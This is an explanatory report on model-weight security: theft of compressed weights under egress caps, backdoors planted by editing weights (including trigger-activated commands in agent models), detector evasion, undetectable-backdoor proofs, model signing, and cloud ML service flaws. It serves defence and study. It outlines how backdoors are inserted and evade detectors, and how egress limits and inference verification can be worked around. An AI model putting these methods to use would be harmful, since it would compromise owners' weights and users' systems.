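The labels in the published table are confusing because the rows marked "low compression" have the fewest bits per parameter and are therefore the most compressed.

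The result at 1.15 bits is the most worrying for owners. The file is about 14 times smaller than the original (the paper rounds this to 16), and the score fell by only 1.6 points. Repairing the model took a billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, about 0.01% of what the developer originally used. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same training, so the knowledge must have come from the stolen weights.

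MMLU probably understates the damage. The paper also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text, and the average error, or log loss, rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This means the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The thief would have a useful but noticeably worse model.

The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at 3.01 bits the thief's method was no better than AQLM. However, Brown and colleagues repaired it with 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

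They suspect the opposite. When they compressed Llama-3-70B, a public model with 70 billion parameters, 160-fold to 0.1 bits per parameter, the decompressed weights stayed very close to the originals. But they measured only the error in the weights, not whether the model could still answer questions, so the result is a reason for concern but not yet evidence that such a theft would work.

The 1/32 ratio in the worked example corresponds to 0.5 bits per parameter, which is lower than any setting in the table. But *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports compression down to 0.5 bits with "tolerable" loss of performance, and *BTC-LLM* (2025) describes a method that works at 0.7 bits. Both methods were designed for running models, so they could not rely on slow repairs to the compressed model, as a thief could.

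However, some evidence suggests that compression becomes difficult at very low precision. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) describes compression to 2 bits or fewer as still much harder than compression to 3 or 4. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that 1.58 bits, enough to store one of three values, is the limiting precision for a model's weights. That limit does not necessarily apply to a thief, who decompresses the model before running it at full precision.

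The main conclusion doesn't depend on the 1/32 ratio. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the text-only theft would take 431 days and succeed 65% of the time. Even ordinary 4-bit compression would cut the time to 1,500 days and raise the chance of success from 0.25% to 22%.

### Egress limits

All these thefts are slow only because the owner has capped outgoing traffic. Without a cap, the one-gigabit connection would carry the whole 3.6 TB model in eight hours. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, explains why caps are attractive. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB by any method, so the owner doesn't have to predict the attack. However, compression increases how much of a model fits into 10 GB, from 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each to 160 billion at 0.5 bits each.

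The cap on outgoing data must be high enough to serve customers, but the owner may be able to lower it by compressing the model's answers before they leave, since text is generally easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes a stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model outside the data centre questions the most capable model, receives only very short answers, and writes the full reply itself. A thief would then have very little traffic in which to hide stolen weights, but customers would no longer receive text written by the best model.

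*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to reduce s, the share of traffic that can carry hidden data. A language model generates its words partly at random, but a computer can reproduce them if it has the "seed", the number that started the random sequence. The owner logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate server reruns a random sample of the requests. Answers that haven't been tampered with should match the rerun except for small rounding differences, so a thief can hide data only within those differences.

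In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry stolen data. The paper estimates that covertly copying a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure assumes an intruder can fill all the traffic with stolen data. For an intruder already limited to a tenth of the traffic, as in the worked example, the slowdown would be closer to 20-fold than 200-fold. The estimate also assumes that the weights cannot be compressed. Compressing them 14-fold would reduce 200 days to about two weeks.

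The scheme works only if the intruder cannot tamper with the log or the checking server and has no other way to get data out. An owner who rents all of these machines from one host still has to trust that host.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's egress limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. Anthropic wrote that introducing them had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

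In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the limits make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It did not claim that its protections would stop states that specifically target it, or insiders with persistent access to the systems that process weights. Its security work from April 2026 onwards included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

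Outsiders cannot judge how much protection egress limits provide, because none of these accounts gives the size of the limits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists egress limits among ten controls that protect the weights. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version of its report and did not say which six.

Customers can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In 2025 Anthropic required such partners to have security controls equivalent to its own and listed nine of these controls, including audit logs and penetration tests. The list did not include egress limits, though it may have been incomplete. Each host's egress limit matters because a thief can choose the host with the loosest one.

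### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the model. The first makes the weights harder to compress. Compression works by exploiting regularities, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each table of weights. This made the model only 3 to 10% harder to compress, and the results were noisy. If a thief had to send 10% more data, the 188-day theft would take 206 days.

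Another defence, which the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, is to rewrite the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. This works because some parts of a language model depend only on the product of two tables of weights. The owner can change both tables and keep the product the same, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. Pieces that a thief copied before a rewrite will then not fit with pieces copied after it.

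An attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. The product of the two tables never changes, so the attacker can use it to convert pieces from different days into the same standard form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a model and got the layer working again with only tens of steps of training. Recovering every layer at once proved much harder, so they haven't shown that the attack works on a whole model. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which made recovery less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%. They expect a skilled attacker to filter such noise out.

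They consider forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. A forensic watermark is a hidden message in the weights that identifies where a stolen copy came from. Their version encodes a 128-bit message, such as the time and the data centre, through tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. An owner who uses two hosts could mark each copy differently and use a recovered copy's watermark to identify which host it leaked from.

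After further training on 1.2 million tokens, the owner could still read the watermark's whole message without errors. That is a weak test, because repairing a heavily compressed model took between 50 million and a billion tokens in the same paper. The tests did not cover deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, or compression, which might damage it.

Even a durable watermark does not stop theft, though it can help the owner find the leak and take legal action. To read the watermark, the owner has to examine the stolen weights, and cannot do so if the thief keeps the model private or sells only its answers.

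## Whether tampering with a stored model can be detected

An attacker who alters a stored model leaves evidence in its files, unlike one who only copies it. How easily the owner can detect the change depends on the attacker's goal. Sabotage that lowers a model's accuracy shows up in an ordinary test if the drop exceeds the test's margin of error. A model that normally answers 70% of questions correctly will vary by about three points either way on a new set of 1,000 questions, so a smaller drop could be mistaken for chance variation. A backdoor is harder to find because the model performs normally until it receives a trigger, an input that the attacker chose.

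Security specialists have partly neglected integrity, the protection of files from unauthorised change. RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft, but its later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, covers both altered and stolen weights, and researchers have studied backdoors for years. Practice lags behind this work, since the common standard for signing models dates only from 2025.

### Edits that ordinary tests miss

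Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, but someone who can overwrite a finished model can edit its weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this to small image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They looked for neurons, the model's small computing units, that they could switch off without lowering its accuracy. They then strengthened these neurons' response to a small pattern in the picture and connected them to the answer they wanted. The models gave that answer for at least 96% of pictures with the pattern, and accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most about three percentage points. The edit took between a few minutes and an hour and needed 50 to 250 sample pictures.

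In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered a single fact in GPT-J-6B, a public language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They put the edited model on Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original publisher's. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. That test was unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon, but an owner has the same problem with any benchmark, since none can cover every fact. Huynh and Hardouin had a commercial interest in the result, because their company was building a tool to prove where models come from.

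Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, attacked more recent models that work as agents, running commands on a computer. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites neurons in the model's last layer that are "dormant", meaning that they barely affect its normal predictions. When the trigger appears, each rewritten neuron makes one token of a short command more likely. The command can be short because it only has to fetch a longer program from elsewhere.

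In a model with 8 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues needed to edit only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer. If each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, as is common at that size, they changed about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. They fitted the edit on 23 recorded sessions. The model then predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded 51% of the time when fitted on 23 sessions and 84% when fitted on about 2,400. These rates come from recorded sessions, not from agents acting freely. The attack may not require rare skill, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, discovered the core idea on its own.

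The table compares ordinary test scores before and after direct edits. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

| Edit | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 97% | 94–95% |
| Hong and colleagues | Faces of public figures | 98% | 99% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5–60.4% |
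| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4–65.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% |

The largest drop is on Terminal-Bench, from 41 of 88 tasks to 37, with one attempt at each task. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

An owner can also examine the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 114 edited and 103 unedited models to inspect one at a time, with no clean copy for comparison. They also built a simpler statistical detector that looks for neurons with suspicious features, such as unusually large weights.

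*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) assumes that the owner has a trusted original and wants to check a fine-tuned version of it. A script makes a one-page list of the words that the change in the weights affects most. A language model reads this list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. In the main test, the backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

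A third approach is to run the model and search for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of a Microsoft scanner that does this without being given the trigger or the attacker's aim.

| Detector | Tampered models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 (no verdict on the other 102) |
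| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Statistical detector of Zeng and colleagues | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Bulut's one-page summary | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |

These results are good for a problem that looked nearly hopeless a few years ago, but not good enough for routine screening. If one stored model in 1,000 contained a backdoor, the statistical detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each backdoor it found, and an owner would soon stop taking its warnings seriously. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

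The detectors also had fairly easy targets. All 114 edited models were variants of three originals, and the statistical detector was trained on some variants and tested on others. Bulut's models had only 270 million parameters. His method missed all 48 backdoored adapters and all 12 models in which the backdoor changed a single character of the web address. Comparing the two models' outputs on six example tasks takes little compute, and it found 46 of the 47 backdoors in the main test and 41 of the 48 in adapters, so reading the weights has no proven advantage over running the model.

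Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method, who would probably be harder to detect. Hong and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, mostly by making the trigger pattern larger. Neural Cleanse then detected their models at most 10% of the time, while the backdoor still worked more than 98% of the time. They expect that there will never be a complete defence, just as no tool can find every piece of malicious code in an ordinary program.

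### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

There is a mathematical basis for pessimism about detecting certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to approve or reject loan applications automatically. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a small change to it, perhaps to the last few digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

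"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two main results, which differ in what the examiner can see. In the black-box case, the examiner can only submit inputs and look at the answers. An attacker can backdoor any model by adding a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. The routine changes the answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves the original model's answer alone. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, an examiner would have to forge a signature. Secure signatures can be built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the proof needs only the standard assumption that such functions exist.

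Someone who can read the weights might notice the added routine, but still could not find an input that triggers it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers, in which handling the signatures took significant computing power.

In the white-box case, the examiner sees all the weights and the training data. The main proof here covers a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by the sign of a sum:

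h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where:

- gᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the input, which stays fixed during training
- gᵢ·x is the sum of the products of the numbers in gᵢ and x
- bᵢ is a random shift
- wᵢ is a weight that the network learns

The attacker trains the network as agreed but cheats when generating the random numbers. It chooses a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of their sum and the answer.

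To spot the backdoor, the examiner would have to distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. This is the "continuous learning with errors" problem, and an efficient solution to it would also solve lattice problems that new encryption standards rely on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of neuron, assuming instead that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data (sparse PCA). Both proofs show that a program that could find the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

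The white-box results cover far simpler models than the ones companies now keep in the cloud. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that someone without the key to the Fourier construction can efficiently find even more effective changes to the input than those made with the key. The construction's proof shows that the key stays hidden, but not that it gives the attacker any special power.

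Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks, with a backdoor that is nearly undetectable even to an examiner with unlimited computing power. But the network's first layer must be a fixed random compression of the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Unlike the original backdoor, this one makes the model give almost the same output for two very different inputs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) apply the approach to image classifiers that are already trained. A white-box construction for language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

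For an owner who stores a finished model, the theorem's most important limit is that it concerns an attacker who trains the model, which means the client never has a clean copy. If a host or an intruder changes the file later, the tampering is easier to detect because the owner can compare the stored file with the original.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client with no clean copy may still be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

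The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so if the user repeats the procedure often enough with new random numbers, the majority answer is correct. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x gains little, because the program never receives that x on its own.

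The method relies on the structure of addition, which lets the user split one question into several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that versions of it work for tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or come from a class of functions that includes small decision trees. Nobody has shown that writing a discharge letter or a computer program has this kind of structure.

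More general cleaning methods have weaker guarantees. Further training on clean data reduced the success of Hong and colleagues' backdoors by only about 11%. The 2022 paper also includes a proof that an attacker can rewrite any network so that the usual training procedure doesn't change it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, however, cites a specialised form of training that improved backdoor removal even when the defender did not know the trigger.

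### Comparing the file with a trusted hash

All these difficulties come from trying to work out what billions of numbers do. With a hash, the owner only has to check that the numbers haven't changed. Editing seven neurons changes the hash just as surely as replacing the whole model, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. Even a model with a provably undetectable backdoor fails this check if the attacker planted the backdoor after the owner computed the hash.

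Model signing makes such comparisons possible for people who did not compute the original hash. The main standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
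2. It writes the hashes into a list, or manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate signature file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

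The manifest matters because a large model often consists of dozens of files, and an attacker could do damage by changing only a small one. The user must also check who signed the model, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key and produce a valid signature.

Signing a model stored in a cloud bucket fixes a weakness in the model registry described earlier, where an approval covers whatever file is at the approved address. Checking the signature is quick for most models. If a processor hashes 1 GB a second, the 140 GB model takes a little over two minutes and the 980 GB checkpoint about 16. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hashing on ordinary processors as too slow to repeat at every stage for the largest models, and proposes using GPUs instead.

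Publishers have begun to adopt signing, though much of the software is still immature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing tool in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model repository, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This would make signing easier for authors, but a signature added during upload cannot reveal earlier changes to the model.

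IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* is a technology preview, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, an October 2025 release of its signing library, was still labelled "alpha". Signatures offer no protection unless someone checks them, and none of these publishers reports how many users do.

### What a valid signature leaves open

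A valid signature shows who signed the model and that the files have not changed since, but not that the model was sound when it was signed. If the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example signs its backdoored loan classifier, the bank will see a valid signature. An owner will also see one if an employee edits the weights before the model is signed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has users first decide whether to trust the signer, because signers can make false claims.

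An old version of a model keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could replace the current version with an old one that has a known fault. The owner would notice only by checking the version as well as the signature. A dishonest host could also report a match without comparing anything, so the owner needs to run the check on a machine that the host doesn't control, or have other proof of what the host's machine did.

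Signatures also stop applying when somebody converts the model. Many users run a compressed copy, often made by a third party, whose hash differs from the signed original's. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

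Compressed models are hard to check against their originals mostly because of poor record-keeping. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published details, but once they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly. A third party that compresses a model can sign the file, which proves where the file came from but not that it is a faithful copy of the original. Owners who compress their own models can avoid the problem by doing so on a trusted machine and signing the result before upload.

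Finally, the check covers the files only until the software loads them. It cannot detect later changes to the copy in memory, such as the bit flips that researchers have caused in GPU memory. A user who receives answers over a network is even less able to detect tampering. In a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif writes that no production system signs individual answers to tie them to a specific version of a model. A hospital that has verified its model's files therefore has no cryptographic proof that the same weights produced a later diagnosis.

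## Weaknesses found in cloud machine-learning services and model repositories

Signing a model does not help much if the service that stores it sends it to the wrong place or runs it beside an attacker's code. Security researchers look for such flaws by opening ordinary customer accounts and attacking their own models and data. They tell the provider what they found before they publish. Much of this work comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and from Wiz, a cloud security company. Both companies sell protection against the problems they describe, so they have a reason to make flaws sound serious. However, the providers fixed most of the flaws below, which suggests that they also considered them serious.

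### A model upload sent to a stranger's bucket

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models, and customers control it through Google's software library. When a customer registers a model from files on its own computer, the library first copies the files to a temporary "staging" storage bucket, and Google's service collects them from there. In the Unit 42 report *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) showed that an outsider could arrange to own that bucket.

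If the customer did not choose a staging bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project ID, the words "vertex-staging" and the region. Project IDs are often public, so an attacker could work out the name. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and an attacker could claim the name first without any access to the customer's account. The library checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. If the attacker had created the bucket and opened it to all Google Cloud users, the library uploaded the customer's model to it.

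The attacker would then have a copy of the model. Altering it was harder because Google's service read the file soon after the upload, so Hadad prepared a small program that ran whenever a file arrived. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* gives the timings from the test.

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The customer's library uploads the model |
| 0.80 seconds | The attacker's program detects it |
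| 1.43 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file |
| 2.46 seconds | Google's service reads the replacement |

The attacker replaced the model with about a second to spare. The test model was 601 bytes, so the timings could be different for a 140 GB model, though the malicious replacement could still be tiny. The attacker could no longer change the file once Google's service had read it, but by then the service had already read the malicious version.

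The replacement was a pickle-based file, so its code ran when the customer deployed the model and the serving container opened the file. The code requested an access token from the machine's metadata server, which gives credentials to programs on a cloud machine, and sent the token to the attacker. The token belonged to an account in a "tenant project", an area Google owns and uses to run customers' models. It let Unit 42 read the files of other models deployed in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. Unit 42 could also list the names of the customer's data tables, see who had access to them, and read Google's internal logs for the project. Unit 42 did all this in its test environment, so the work doesn't show that an attacker could have reached other customers' models.

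The attack worked only if the customer left the bucket name unset and its default staging bucket did not yet exist in that region. A team using Vertex AI in a region for the first time could easily meet both conditions in normal use.

Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library and reported it on 5 March 2026. Google gave it top priority. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket name, and version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing ownership check. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Customers install the library themselves, so an old copy in a forgotten notebook or automated job stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. Checking the model's signature before opening the file would have stopped the malicious code from running, but the attacker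 would still have had the original model.

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-2473, affected Vertex AI Experiments, a separate feature for tracking training runs. It also relied on predictable bucket names and allowed an outsider to steal models, alter them and run code. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced it on 20 February 2026, before Unit 42 had reported the upload flaw. According to the bulletin, it affected versions from 1.21.0 until the fix in 1.133.0, and customers need not do anything. In GCVE's database entry, *CVE-2026-2473* (2026), an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none".

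A customer with version 1.139.0 was therefore protected against CVE-2026-2473 but not against the upload flaw, a second instance of the same mistake in Google's library. The upload flaw had no CVE number when The Hacker News covered it, so an owner who tracks vulnerabilities only by number could have missed it. Hadad found it with the help of a language model, which searched the code for places where a customer's details determined the name of a cloud resource, and attackers can search in the same way.

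### Accounts with more access than they need

The stolen token was valuable because the account behind it could read more than one model. Unit 42 had already described such an account in *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024. Its researchers deployed a malicious model in their own Vertex AI project, as a data scientist might do by accident after downloading one from a public repository. The model ran under an account called "custom-online-prediction", which could copy the files of every model deployed in the project. These included the adapters of customised language models, even though Google had disabled the export button for such models in its control panel.

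*ModeLeak* also described a second route. Anyone with permission to start a custom training job could use it to act as a more powerful account, which could read, change and delete the project's storage buckets. Google fixed both problems, but the token that Unit 42 stole in 2026 came from an account with the same name as the one in 2024, and it could again read other models' files. The earlier fix had evidently not limited that account to a single model.

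Vertex AI also runs AI agents. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) found that the agents' default account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project, so an attacker who took over one agent could copy any weights stored there in readable form, even weights unrelated to that agent. The account could also download private container images belonging to Google. Google confirmed that other controls would have stopped an attacker from altering the images it uses in production.

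In *Double Agent*, a separate report from the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined two Vertex AI services. In the service for agents, someone with permission to update an agent could insert code and take over its default account. The other service runs Ray, a tool for spreading work over many machines. There, someone with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the main machine, obtain its account's token, and then read and write to storage buckets. An owner who gave a contractor this role to look at settings would have had no reason to expect it to allow such access.

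Google handled these reports differently from the bucket flaws. It told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, it changed how customers deploy agents, explained the accounts more fully in its documentation, and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own.

Broad defaults let a new service work immediately, but customers who could restrict it later may not know that there is anything to restrict, because Google creates and manages these accounts itself. Shparaga and Hasson call the accounts "invisible". Until the defaults change, it is probably safest to keep valuable weights in a different project from agents and experiments. *ModeLeak* similarly recommends separating test environments from production.

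### Failures of isolation between tenants

A shared service also has to isolate its customers from one another. This is difficult for a company that runs models, because many models contain code that customers expect to be able to run. Wiz tested several such companies by signing up and uploading malicious models, and was able to run its first command without breaking in.

Hugging Face lets people try uploaded models on its own machines. In April 2024 Wiz reported that it had altered a copy of GPT-2, a small public language model, so that the file ran Wiz's commands when Hugging Face loaded it. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but it still ran them because so many users relied on the format. From inside the model's container, Wiz obtained the credentials of the underlying machine and used them to read secrets that could have given it access to other customers'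 private models. Wiz could also overwrite other customers' container images in a separate Hugging Face service that builds and hosts small applications. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix these flaws.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a less obvious problem at Replicate, a smaller company that runs models for its customers. Each customer's model shared a network connection with a trusted program that fetched requests from a central queue. Because the traffic was unencrypted and the program had already logged in to the queue, Wiz could insert its own commands into the connection. It redirected a request to a server it controlled, where it could read the user's input and change the model's answer. The request came from another of Wiz's own accounts, but the queue served many customers, whose requests could have been redirected the same way.

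In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke of Replicate wrote that the team had known the traffic needed encryption, but believed that the isolation between containers gave them time to add it. They had overlooked the shared network. Replicate blocked the attack just over two weeks after Wiz's first report and found no evidence that anyone else had used it.

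The most extensive access was at SAP, a large business software company. Wiz's *SAPwned* (2024) describes five flaws in SAP AI Core, its service for training and running models. SAP blocked customers' programs from reaching its internal network, but Wiz found a permitted setting that exempted its program from the block. Several internal systems then required no password. Six file stores held code and training data in folders labelled by customer, and a tool for installing software gave Wiz full control of the cluster, the group of machines running the service. Wiz could then read the credentials customers had entered to let SAP's service fetch their data, including keys to their AWS accounts. A weakness at SAP could therefore have exposed customers' own cloud accounts. Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised.

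SAP first patched the service in February 2024, but Wiz bypassed the patch within two weeks using two new flaws. SAP finished fixing the service in May.

Many hosts also rely on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), a conference talk by two Wiz researchers, described a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked that certain file locations were safe before using them, but a malicious container could change where they led between the check and the use, and then access the host machine's whole file system.

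Ben-Sasson and Riancho used this flaw to find the password for Replicate's central request queue, which gave them a new route to the queue after Replicate had closed the first. At DigitalOcean, another cloud company, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which made customers' models, source code and secrets accessible. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit.

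Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (July 2025) then reported another way out of the container, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The toolkit ran a helper program with full rights on the host machine, which accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A container image built from three lines of instructions could therefore make the helper load the attacker's code. Wiz called this a "systemic risk" because so many cloud services use the toolkit. But the published test was on a single machine, and the danger to other customers depends on what else separates them. If a host gives each customer a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside their own virtual machine. Wiz recommends a second barrier of this kind rather than relying on containers alone.

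### Shared causes and what the demonstrations prove

Most of these attacks succeeded because several ordinary weaknesses were present together. In the Vertex AI upload attack, the library relied on a bucket's name to establish who owned it, the model file could run code, and the account that opened the file could read other models. Correcting any of these weaknesses would have limited the damage. An ownership check would have kept the model out of the attacker's bucket. The safetensors format would have prevented the file from running code, although the attacker could still have stolen or altered the model. An account with narrower permissions would have exposed one model instead of several.

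SAP and Replicate let customers upload whole programs by design, so safer file formats would not have helped. Their security depends on permissions and on the barriers between customers. SAP trusted anything that reached its internal network, so one mistake at the network's edge exposed everything inside.

A demonstration shows that an attack was possible when researchers tried it, often between accounts they controlled, but not how often anyone else has used it. Researchers also choose their targets and rarely publish failed attempts, so nobody can use these reports to estimate what share of services are vulnerable. A lack of known exploitation is reassuring but not conclusive, because a provider can find traces of an attack only if it kept suitable logs.

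The providers have since closed nearly all of these paths. After the first report, Google took 41 days to finish fixing the upload flaw, NVIDIA took 59 days to publish its bulletin on the second toolkit flaw, and SAP took 111 days. Customers were exposed throughout that time and for an unknown period before the flaws were reported.

### Malicious files in public repositories

Large scans of public repositories can count malicious models, which demonstrations cannot do. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, a program that loads a model on an isolated machine, gives it a sample input and records what it does to the computer. The program looks for sequences of actions that no model needs to perform, such as reading a password file and then sending data of a similar size to an outside server.

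Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese repository ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in every 2,600 scanned there. Thirty of the 41 started other programs or ran scripts, and 14 made suspicious outside connections (some did both).

They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Researchers or hobbyists may have made some of the others to test what they could get past the scanners. One file that Ali and Case added to their list of malicious patterns only ran a standard command that creates an empty file.

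The first real case was disguised as a version of the public model Qwen2. Its weights should have been about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 kB. Opening it gave the attacker a remote command line on the user's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The second case collected information about the user's machine, including its list of user accounts, and sent it to outside servers.

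Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models among 224,164, again including two cases of real malware. One of these two already had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, less than an hour after upload. That many downloads of an unknown model within an hour suggests that most came from automated programs, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people an attack has harmed.

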